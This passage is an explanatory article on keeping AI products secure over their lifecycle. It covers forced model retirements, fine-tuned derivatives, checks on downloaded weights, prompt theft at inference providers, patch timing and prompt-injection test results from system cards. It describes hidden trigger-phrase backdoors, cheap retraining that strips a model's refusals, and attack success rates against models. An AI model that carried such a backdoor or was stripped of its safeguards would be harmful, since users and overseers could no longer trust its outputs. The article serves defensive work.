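Sometimes requests that worked with the old model fail with its replacement. Anthropic's newer models return an error if the code changes "temperature", a setting that controls how random the replies are. A product maker that lowered it has to remove the setting and find another way to make replies more consistent.

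Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. OpenAI shuts them down along with the model they are based on, and customers cannot start new training jobs on its self-serve platform after 6 January 2027. A company with a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January, so it has to start training a replacement by 6 January or do without one.

Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told customers of its office automation software that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. Leaving the change to customers is reasonable when they picked the model themselves, but the email assistant's customers didn't, so its maker has to handle the change for them.

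Retirement does have one security benefit, since it eventually forces everyone off the old model and its weaknesses. Users who have downloaded a model's weights are never forced to switch.

### Downloaded weights and the models made from them

Most people who download weights get them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño and Franch, 2023) studied more than 380,000 models there. It classified changes as corrective (repairing faults), perfective (improving something that already works), or adaptive (keeping up with changes elsewhere).

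*When Models Meet Users* (2026), a review of such research, reports that maintenance on the site is mainly perfective. As a model ages, changes to its weights become rarer relative to changes to its documentation and settings. A recent "last updated" date may therefore mean only that someone has edited the description. A model whose weights rarely change isn't necessarily neglected, because developers often publish an improved model under a new name. The product maker then has to notice the new model and decide whether to switch.

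Many models on the site are themselves modified versions of others. In simple terms, fine-tuning adds a set of changes, Δ, to the weights of a base model:

*W*<sub>derived</sub> = *W*<sub>base</sub> + Δ.

A fine-tuned model inherits any weakness in its base model unless the fine-tuning happens to remove it. When the supplier repairs the base model, the fine-tuned model still contains the old weights. Adding the weight changes from the earlier fine-tuning to the new base is risky because they were trained to suit the old base and could undo the repair. It is safer to repeat the fine-tuning on the new base and test the result, which is possible only if the company has kept its training data and settings.

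The maintenance figures don't measure how often repairs reach derived models, but a repair is less likely to reach a model the more companies it has to pass through. If three companies in turn each had an 80 per cent chance of adopting the repair from the one before, it would reach the third only 51 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>3</sup>).

Companies further down the chain may not know which base model they are using. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, a Cursor customer who read about a weakness in Moonshot's model had no reason to think it affected them.

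### Chinese open models and the cost of removing them

Composer 2 was one of the examples in a 20 November report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026), who warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's figure that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models.

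The chairs' foreword to the report says that replacing these models "can take months of work". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, wrote that the report warned it would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but the foreword applies those figures to earlier technology, particularly telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid $5 billion to replace.

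Evidence from companies also suggests that replacing a model takes months. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had put 25 families of Chinese models into significant use. It estimated that replacing one that was part of a larger system would take up to six months, and said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Removing Chinese models from the whole economy could still take years, because people can rename them, adapt them and pass them on inside other products. But the comparison with Huawei is weak evidence for that, since replacing software doesn't require physical work on phone masts.

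Companies have good reasons to use these models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* argues that users chose DeepSeek's models because the models were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, good enough for many jobs, and let companies keep control of their data. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees accepted that running the models in the US substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. They also found no American open model that matched the combination of price, performance and flexibility.

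Some of the dangers in the report aren't specific to China. People can retrain any downloadable model to remove its safeguards, wherever it was made. According to the report, someone could cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. A concern more specific to China is that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

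For maintenance, the most important question is whether future fixes will be available. According to the foreword, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company could keep running its current copy but might not get a safer version to replace it.

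### What checks on a download can establish

The chairs recommended an AI bill of materials, from which Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot's model. It is one of three common checks on downloaded weights, each with a different purpose.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Which models, datasets and libraries the maker lists as part of the product | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |
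| Cryptographic signature | That the file is the one the holder of a particular key signed | Whether the signer is honest, trained the model well or kept the key secret |
| Malware scan | That the scanner found no harmful program code in the file | How the model behaves |

To sign a model, the supplier hashes the file and uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing even one weight makes the check fail. Malware scans matter because some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. Formats that store only the weights and basic metadata avoid most of this risk.

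A model could have an accurate bill of materials, a genuine supplier signature, and a scan that finds no malicious code, and still have harmful hidden behaviour. For example, somebody could train it to write insecure code only when a request contains a certain three-word phrase. The scan would not detect this because the behaviour comes from the model's weights.

Ordinary testing probably wouldn't find the phrase either. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion (10,000<sup>3</sup>) three-word sequences, so a million tests, each with a different random sequence, would have a 1 in a million chance of including the right one. Better search methods can improve the odds but can't prove that there is nothing to find. The behaviour may not be deliberate, as with the insecure code that followed politically sensitive prompts.

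The checks are still worth doing because they catch altered files and let teams find affected products quickly. But permission limits are again the better protection against hidden behaviour.

### Prompts stolen on the way to the model

A company that uses an open model but doesn't run it sends its prompts to an inference provider, which runs models on its own servers for other companies. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported that attackers had broken into at least three of these providers. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest break-in began in mid-July and none of the three providers knew they had been broken into until the researchers told them.

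Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November. Each contained a unique web link and a fake password or key, so if anyone used either, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. In the largest theft, attackers took every request the researchers sent to one provider during several short periods in late October. They tested some of the stolen keys within hours.

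The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran. The attackers were apparently copying data as it arrived, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the theft. Some requests also carried a "zero data retention" label, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't store them, but it doesn't stop an intruder from copying them.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in when some sellers on a marketplace, where they compete to run models cheaply, turned on logging and collected what customers sent. One routing service was sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. Another seller was secretly adding about 1,000 tokens to every prompt, which could also change how a model behaves.

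OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, responded by removing three of them. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and notified customers who might be affected. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

The Chinese developer MiniMax then acknowledged a different problem. Its security system had extracted web addresses from forwarded prompts, including some with the zero-retention label, and automatically opened some of those addresses (*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*, 2026). MiniMax switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the addresses from its security logs. It found no sign that prompts or replies had otherwise reached third parties.

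Opening links could do real harm with the email assistant, because emails often contain links that give access to whoever opens them, such as password resets and shared documents. The assistant's maker should deal directly with one named provider where possible and remove passwords and access links before sending text to the model. The maker could also put fake keys in its own test messages, as Dragos did, and treat any use of those keys as a breach.

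### How delays add up

Suppose a supplier needs 20 days to retrain its model against a new attack. The product maker then spends 10 days testing the new version, and customers, who install the product on their own computers, take up to 30 days to update:

20 + 10 + 30 = 60 days.

If attackers know about the weakness from the start, the last customers are exposed for 60 days, even though no company took more than 30. If customers update at a steady rate over the second 30 days, the average customer is exposed for 45. A company that fine-tunes the model before the product maker receives it might need another 15 days, which would leave the last customers exposed for 75.

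The product maker can protect customers in the meantime with its own code and permissions, and it can ask for contract terms that let some of the work overlap. These terms would save the most time or trouble:

| Term | Who must meet it | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Report a confirmed weakness within two days, even if there is no fix | Supplier | The maker can restrict permissions sooner |
| Provide each new version for testing 10 days before release | Supplier | Up to 10 days of waiting for tests |
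| Change nothing behind a pinned name without notice, including filters and numerical precision | Supplier or host | Unplanned testing and unexplained faults |
| Keep the old version running for 90 days after its replacement arrives | Supplier | A rushed move with no way back |
| Name the base model and its version | Seller of a derived model | Time spent working out who is affected |
| Name every company that handles prompts, and report any breach within 24 hours | Supplier or host | Months of unnoticed theft |
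| Install security updates within 7 days, or lose risky features until then | Customer | Up to 23 days |

Early access for testing and the 7-day limit for customers would together cut the 60 days to 27. If the supplier releases a different version from the one the maker tested early, the maker will have to repeat some of its tests.

A large supplier may refuse to negotiate with a small company. The company can still compare published terms before choosing a model, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date. Otherwise, the best substitute for a good contract is a second model that the company has already tested.

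### A forced model change in the email assistant

Some months after the researcher's report, the supplier announces that it will retire the assistant's model in 60 days. A recommended replacement is already available.

On the first day, the maker's engineers search their code for every use of the old model. They find that it also grades replies in the test suite, so they choose a new grader. They also run the old model on the whole suite while they still can and save its replies for future comparisons.

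The tests take 10 days. The new model follows hidden instructions in 12 of 1,200 varied attacks, compared with 48 for the old one. But on 1,000 ordinary tasks, it gets 60 wrong that the old model got right. When the old model is run twice, the second run gets only 20 wrong that the first got right. The difference is 4 percentage points, which exceeds the product maker's limit of 1.

In 38 of the 60 cases, the new model put a friendly sentence before its request to use a tool, and the assistant's code couldn't read the request. GPT-4's formatting marks caused much the same problem. The engineers spend five days changing the code to accept such requests and another 10 repeating the tests. Newly broken tasks fall to 22, within the limit. The maker releases the new model to 1 per cent of customers on day 27, 10 per cent on day 30 and everyone on day 33.

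That leaves 27 days for the maker to return to the old model if customers find something the tests missed. If it had spent all 60 days testing, it could not have switched back. It needs another fallback after the retirement date, so it tests a model from a different supplier with the current code and permission limits.

If the second round of tests had also failed, the maker could have kept the old model, the usual response, only until day 60. It could then have accepted some worse replies and warned its customers, or switched off automatic replies and offered only drafts. Loosening the permission limits to make the new model more useful would have been a mistake.

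This plan would have been impossible with DigitalOcean's default notice of 14 days, since one round of tests and a staged release take 16 days even if nothing goes wrong. To prepare for such short notice, the maker could run its main tests on an alternative model every three months, so that only a short final check would remain in an emergency.

If the assistant had run on downloaded weights, no supplier would have forced the change, and the maker could have kept the weaker model indefinitely. A company that uses downloaded weights should set a retirement date for each model when first releasing it, and require a manager to justify any extension in writing.

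## Evidence that the lifecycle works

Repeated testing, staged releases and a spare model would take a lot of the email assistant maker's time, so it matters whether they make its customers safer. Data from ordinary software leave little doubt that many organisations patch too slowly, and some AI models have become much harder to fool in particular tests. Showing that a whole lifecycle reduces harm is much more difficult, because attackers, models and products all change while a company is adopting it.

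### What would count as success

A company could count the vulnerabilities in its product, measure its exposure windows, count successful attacks, or add up the harm to customers. The aim is to reduce harm, but harm is the hardest of these to measure, and all four can change for reasons unrelated to security.

| Measure | Why it might improve when security hasn't | Why it might get worse when security has improved |
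|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | Staff search less, or record several flaws as one | Better tools turn up old flaws |
| Exposure window | The company leaves out flaws it hasn't fixed | Better logs reveal that attackers knew about a flaw earlier |
| Successful attacks | Attackers go after somebody else, or the logs miss them | Better monitoring catches attacks that used to go unnoticed |
| Harm to customers | Luck, or victims who never learn how their data got out | The product gains customers with more sensitive data |

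Suppose the email assistant has 40 vulnerabilities one year and its maker finds a quarter of them. The next year it has 30, but the maker has better tools and finds 60 per cent. The number found rises from 10 to 18 even though the product has improved.

Two teams searching separately can help with this problem. If team A finds 20 vulnerabilities, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then B found half of A's. If B also found about half of all the vulnerabilities in the product, the total is roughly

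*N* ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two teams found 25 different vulnerabilities between them, so about 5 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes their findings overlap more than they would by chance.

Counting vulnerabilities is only useful if people agree on what one vulnerability is. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a July 2022 expert workshop, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) describe deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. They give the example of wearing sunglasses, which makes face recognition harder but is hardly an attack. If an email assistant obeys hidden text in 100 different wordings, its maker could reasonably report one vulnerability or 100, so an attack success rate is usually more informative than a count.

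Harm is easier to define, but serious incidents are rare. A product that averages one every ten years has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one in any given year, whether or not its maker follows a lifecycle.

### Microsoft's evidence from its own products

Microsoft's early case for its lifecycle relied on counts of serious vulnerabilities in products such as Windows and SQL Server, which fell after the company changed how it built them. But Microsoft was assessing its own process, and it had no control group of similar products that other teams built the old way over the same period. Without one, nobody can separate the effect of the lifecycle from other changes, such as attackers turning to different software or programmers everywhere learning to avoid buffer overruns. Windows Server 2003 also had its security push before the formal lifecycle began, so it is better evidence for the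 push than for the routine process that replaced it.

Microsoft's figures from March 2024 show that in pilots of CodeQL, a static analysis tool, teams dealt with 92 per cent of action items in good time, and the number of pilot services using the tool rose by 77 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that teams did the work. It doesn't establish that customers suffered fewer attacks, and the other 8 per cent of action items could have included the most dangerous flaws.

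### How fast organisations patch

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. Excluding breaches that came from employees' mistakes or misuse, attackers most often got in by exploiting a vulnerability (31 per cent). Credential abuse, such as logging in with a stolen password, had been the most common way in but fell to 13 per cent. Even perfect patching would therefore have blocked the way in for less than a third of these breaches, and some of those attackers would have found another route.

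CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, which organisations should fix first. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of them in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. CyberScoop reports that the sample included more than 13,000 organisations.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives Qualys's account of more than a billion anonymised records that the company, which sells patching products, supplied to Verizon. An instance in the table is roughly one vulnerability from CISA's catalogue on one machine. The figures do not necessarily mean that security teams had become less diligent.

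| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability | 27% | 35% |
| Closed by then | About 216 million | About 343 million |
| Patched before CISA listed the vulnerability | 16.6% | 12.1% |

The third row follows from the first two. Organisations closed about 59 per cent more instances within 28 days than the year before but still fell further behind, because the workload grew by 78 per cent. Readers need both the percentages and the number of instances closed to see that organisations did more work while the backlog grew.

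Abbasi also reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at 9 days. This probably differs from Verizon's 43 days because the two figures measure different things. If a company has ten vulnerable machines and patches nine of them on day 9 and the last on day 43, its median per machine is 9 days but its time to a full fix is 43. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, so the longer figure is the better guide to exposure. A company that reports the shorter figure isn't lying, but its customers should also ask how long the last machines took to patch.

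Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached a limit that extra staff and tools can't overcome, and that companies need automated repair, a conclusion that suits what Qualys sells. Verizon suggests more tentatively that such a limit may exist. The data show demand growing faster than output, but can't show what would have happened if organisations had hired more people. A minority of organisations consistently do better than the rest, and they all patch likely targets without waiting for CISA to list them. Copying this habit is sensible, though bigger budgets or newer systems may explain part of these organisations' better results.

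### How fast attackers move

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that attackers exploited vulnerabilities an average of 7 days before a patch was available. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 1 day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The trend is alarming, but patching can still help even when the average exploit comes before the patch. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 70 days before the patch and seven flaws 20 days after it. The average is 7 days before the patch, yet a company that always patched within 20 days would have been safe from seven of the ten. For the other three, only a protection that was already in place, such as a permission limit, would have helped. The average also leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits.

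These figures are already somewhat dated, because Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). In early November 2026, UK officials had seen software makers finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities but had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, though they expected one (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

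### The NCSC's claim about good practice

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. It also said that nearly everything it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice", which looks like a strong claim for secure practice. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the statement from the NCSC blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026).

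The claim is about attacks made with AI, not attacks on AI products. The NCSC was describing AI agents that break into ordinary systems through familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected API. Good practice would help a great deal if such an agent attacked the email assistant's servers, but the claim doesn't cover whether the assistant obeys hidden text in an email. The NCSC's David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent that completely.

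Even for ordinary systems, the statement is a judgement about what would have stopped past attacks. The NCSC did not compare organisations that followed good practice with those that didn't. It also noted that the current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so quieter attacks may be missing from what it saw. Still, the judgement is plausible because none of the weaknesses were new.

The message is also old. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses urged to ensure they do cyber security basics* quotes Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, saying that the basics would have prevented or greatly reduced almost every incident the agency had investigated in the previous year. If that has been true for years, the main difficulty is getting organisations to do the basics everywhere and on time, which fits Verizon's 26 per cent. A process that only tells people what to do will not fix that,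 but one that makes the work routine might.

The claim may not hold for long. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

### Prompt injection in successive Claude models

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, contain the closest thing to a before-and-after record for AI products. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 compares that model with earlier ones on two tests from the security company Gray Swan. One is a benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose these attacks from public competitions because they worked on many models. The other uses Shade, an automated attacker that makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

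| Model | Benchmark: attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Shade: attempts that succeed | Shade: scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did much better than Fable 5 on the benchmark, but the two were about equally vulnerable to Shade, and the small difference there could easily be chance. Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on the benchmark and much better against Shade, so the models' ranking depends on the test. Sonnet 5 did best against Shade. Attacks succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts and 7 of the 40 scenarios when it reasoned before answering, as the models in the table did, and in 0.15 per cent of attempts and 4 scenarios when it didn't. Google's tests of Gemini showed a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

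Shade is a tougher test than the benchmark, but it isn't fully adaptive either. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so a new model may look better partly because the attacks suit its predecessors. On the other hand, few real attackers could both train on the same 40 scenarios they attack and try each one 200 times, as Shade could.

In many of its products, Anthropic also runs probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. With the probes on, Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26 to 2.05 per cent of attempts, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

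### How the tests changed

Between one card and the next, Anthropic and Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, so more than a third of the attacks are new. Anthropic stopped reporting results for some older models that had been targets in recent competitions, because attacks tailored to those models made them look worse than models nobody had targeted. Gray Swan also found that some earlier Shade runs labeled "without thinking" had in fact let the model reason before answering.

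The most important change is that Anthropic's results include fallback answers for the first time. When a filter blocks a request because it seems to involve dangerous cyber or biological material, an earlier model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Including these answers makes sense because customers get them too. But the fallback rate was 60 per cent for Fable 5, compared with 23 per cent for Fable 5.1, so the Fable 5 score is a poor measure of the model itself, even though it fairly measures the product.

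Anthropic reports that fallbacks did not make the product less secure on this benchmark. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs with a fallback and 4 of 5,471 without. There were too few successes to support a firm conclusion, since one success in 1,653 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The fallbacks were also concentrated in coding, where attacks rarely worked, while most successes came in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. A fair comparison would run both models on the same scenarios.

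Anthropic tested Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 with fallbacks on the same attacks, so comparing results within the card is reasonable, but comparisons between cards are much less safe. VentureBeat reported that the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 recorded no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. A stronger attacker or harder scenarios could explain the difference between that result and Shade's 31 of 40 scenarios, even if Claude had not become easier to attack in the months between. Under several tests of harmful requests, Anthropic's June card also notes that older models' scores differ from those in previous cards because of routine updates to the tests.

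The February card also reports how often attacks succeeded when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. A single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The 78.6 per cent figure therefore suggests that some situations were easy to exploit and others resisted every attempt. Product makers need to know which kind their own product resembles, because the average doesn't show the difference.

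Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test in the card. In other tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model compared. A company that tracked only prompt injection would have counted the release as progress and missed the low refusal rate.

### How independent the outside tests are

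Gray Swan designed the benchmark tests with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It ran the tests itself, which is better than a supplier testing its own product. But Anthropic published the results, chose which of its models to include and required its blocking filters to be on.

The benchmark allows a comparison between companies. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model not made by Anthropic, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 per cent of the time, and the rate for most others was between 24 and 53 per cent. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their probes against prompt injection, while Anthropic understands that the other models ran on public services that may have had extra safeguards. If so, this difference, if anything, put Claude at a disadvantage. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6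 come from different tests, so they can't be added to this ranking.

A more convincing record would come from a tester that chose the models itself, kept its attacks secret from suppliers, and ran the same set of attacks every quarter alongside a set of new ones. Comparing results on the two sets would show whether progress against old attacks carried over to new ones. The email assistant's maker can do this on a small scale with the attacks it keeps in reserve.

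### What practitioners report

Test scores don't show whether companies follow the rest of the process, such as retesting after a change to the system prompt. Researchers have to ask the people who do the work, and the answers depend heavily on who replies.

The workshop that Musser and colleagues describe brought together people from industry, universities, law and government. Participants expected that developers who can't fully patch a model would be more likely to leave it in use with known vulnerabilities and concentrate on reducing the risk. They also noted that most attacks on AI systems had so far taken place in research settings, though prompt injection against commercial assistants has since made this less true. Musser and colleagues present recommendations that most participants supported, though not all 17 authors endorse every one. These are the informed opinions of an invited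 group from before ChatGPT's release, and they can't establish how common any practice is.

The CVE Program's July 2026 forum produced more recent accounts, but its participants were also self-selected and mostly discussed vulnerability reports in general.

Selection of this kind can distort a survey badly. Suppose 30 per cent of AI product teams retest after every prompt change, and these teams are three times as likely as others to answer a survey on security. Among those who reply, the share that retests will be

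(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 56%.

Researchers could get better evidence by drawing a random sample of products, reporting how many makers refused to take part, and asking for the date and result of the last test instead of whether the company "has a process". A larger sample would not help, because it would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. Customers could also ask their suppliers for the date and result of the last test.

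### A trial of the whole process

None of this evidence compares similar products made with and without a full AI lifecycle. Zhang and colleagues' framework covers the whole process, from design to monitoring, and divides security work among eight roles, from business managers to a dedicated security engineer. Their pedestrian-detection case study gives engineers a detailed example to follow, but it covers only one system, and they carried it out themselves.

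A large company could run a proper comparison by introducing the lifecycle to its product teams at different times. Suppose it has 24 teams and draws lots to decide their order:

| Quarter | Teams using the lifecycle | Teams still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 | 0 |

Managers may find a staggered rollout easier to accept than leaving half the teams out, because every team gets the lifecycle within about a year. Drawing lots for the order matters because the keenest teams would otherwise volunteer to go first, and they may already be the most secure.

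The main measure could be a quarterly drill in which independent testers give every team the same new attack on the same day and time how long each takes to protect its product. The testers would not know which teams had started the lifecycle. They would also run a hidden set of attacks, record the hours engineers spent, and count the ordinary tasks each update broke, so that a lifecycle that made products safer but much less useful would not count as a success.

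Suppose the six teams that start in the second quarter cut their average time from 20 days to 12. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the lifecycle with 8 days. But if the waiting teams also improved, from 20 days to 17, perhaps because a supplier began delivering fixes sooner, the lifecycle's share is

(20 − 12) − (20 − 17) = 5 days.

With all five quarters, analysts would fit a model of the form

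time = team's usual level + effect of the quarter + *τ* × *L* + chance variation,

where *L* is 1 for a team using the lifecycle and 0 for a team still waiting. The estimate of *τ* is the change due to the lifecycle, and in this example it would be about −5 days.

The number of drills needed depends on how much the times vary. If the standard deviation is 10 days, detecting a 5-day improvement with 80 per cent power takes about 63 drills with the lifecycle and 63 without. The schedule above provides 60 of each, which is slightly too few. Repeated drills in one team are also likely to give similar results, which weakens the evidence further. Two drills a quarter would be safer.

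The same company probably could not measure a reduction in serious harm. If 5 per cent of products have a serious incident each year and the lifecycle halves that, the trial would need about 900 product-years in each group to detect the difference. Only several companies together, or an insurer or regulator with access to their records, could collect that much data.

Teams share code, so a filter that an early team builds may also protect teams that are still waiting, making the lifecycle look less effective than it is. Teams that have just started may also try harder because they know managers are interested. The company should give urgent fixes to everyone at once and delay only the routine process, which also narrows the difference between early and waiting teams. Since the lifecycle combines several practices, a good result would not show which of them mattered. A later trial could vary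 one practice at a time, starting with expensive ones such as independent testing of every update.

The company would have an interest in a favourable result, as Microsoft did with Windows. It should therefore publish its measures and analysis plan before the first team starts, and let outsiders analyse the data.

European law may also create a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides products into groups. From December 2027, the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act will apply to AI products that customers install, while products offered only as online services will mostly come under other rules. Researchers could run the same drills on both kinds before and after that date. The comparison would be less reliable than a randomized experiment, because many companies will prepare early and installed products differ from online ones in other ways. Researchers would need to start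 testing well before the deadline, ideally in 2026 or early 2027, to find out whether the two groups' results were already diverging.
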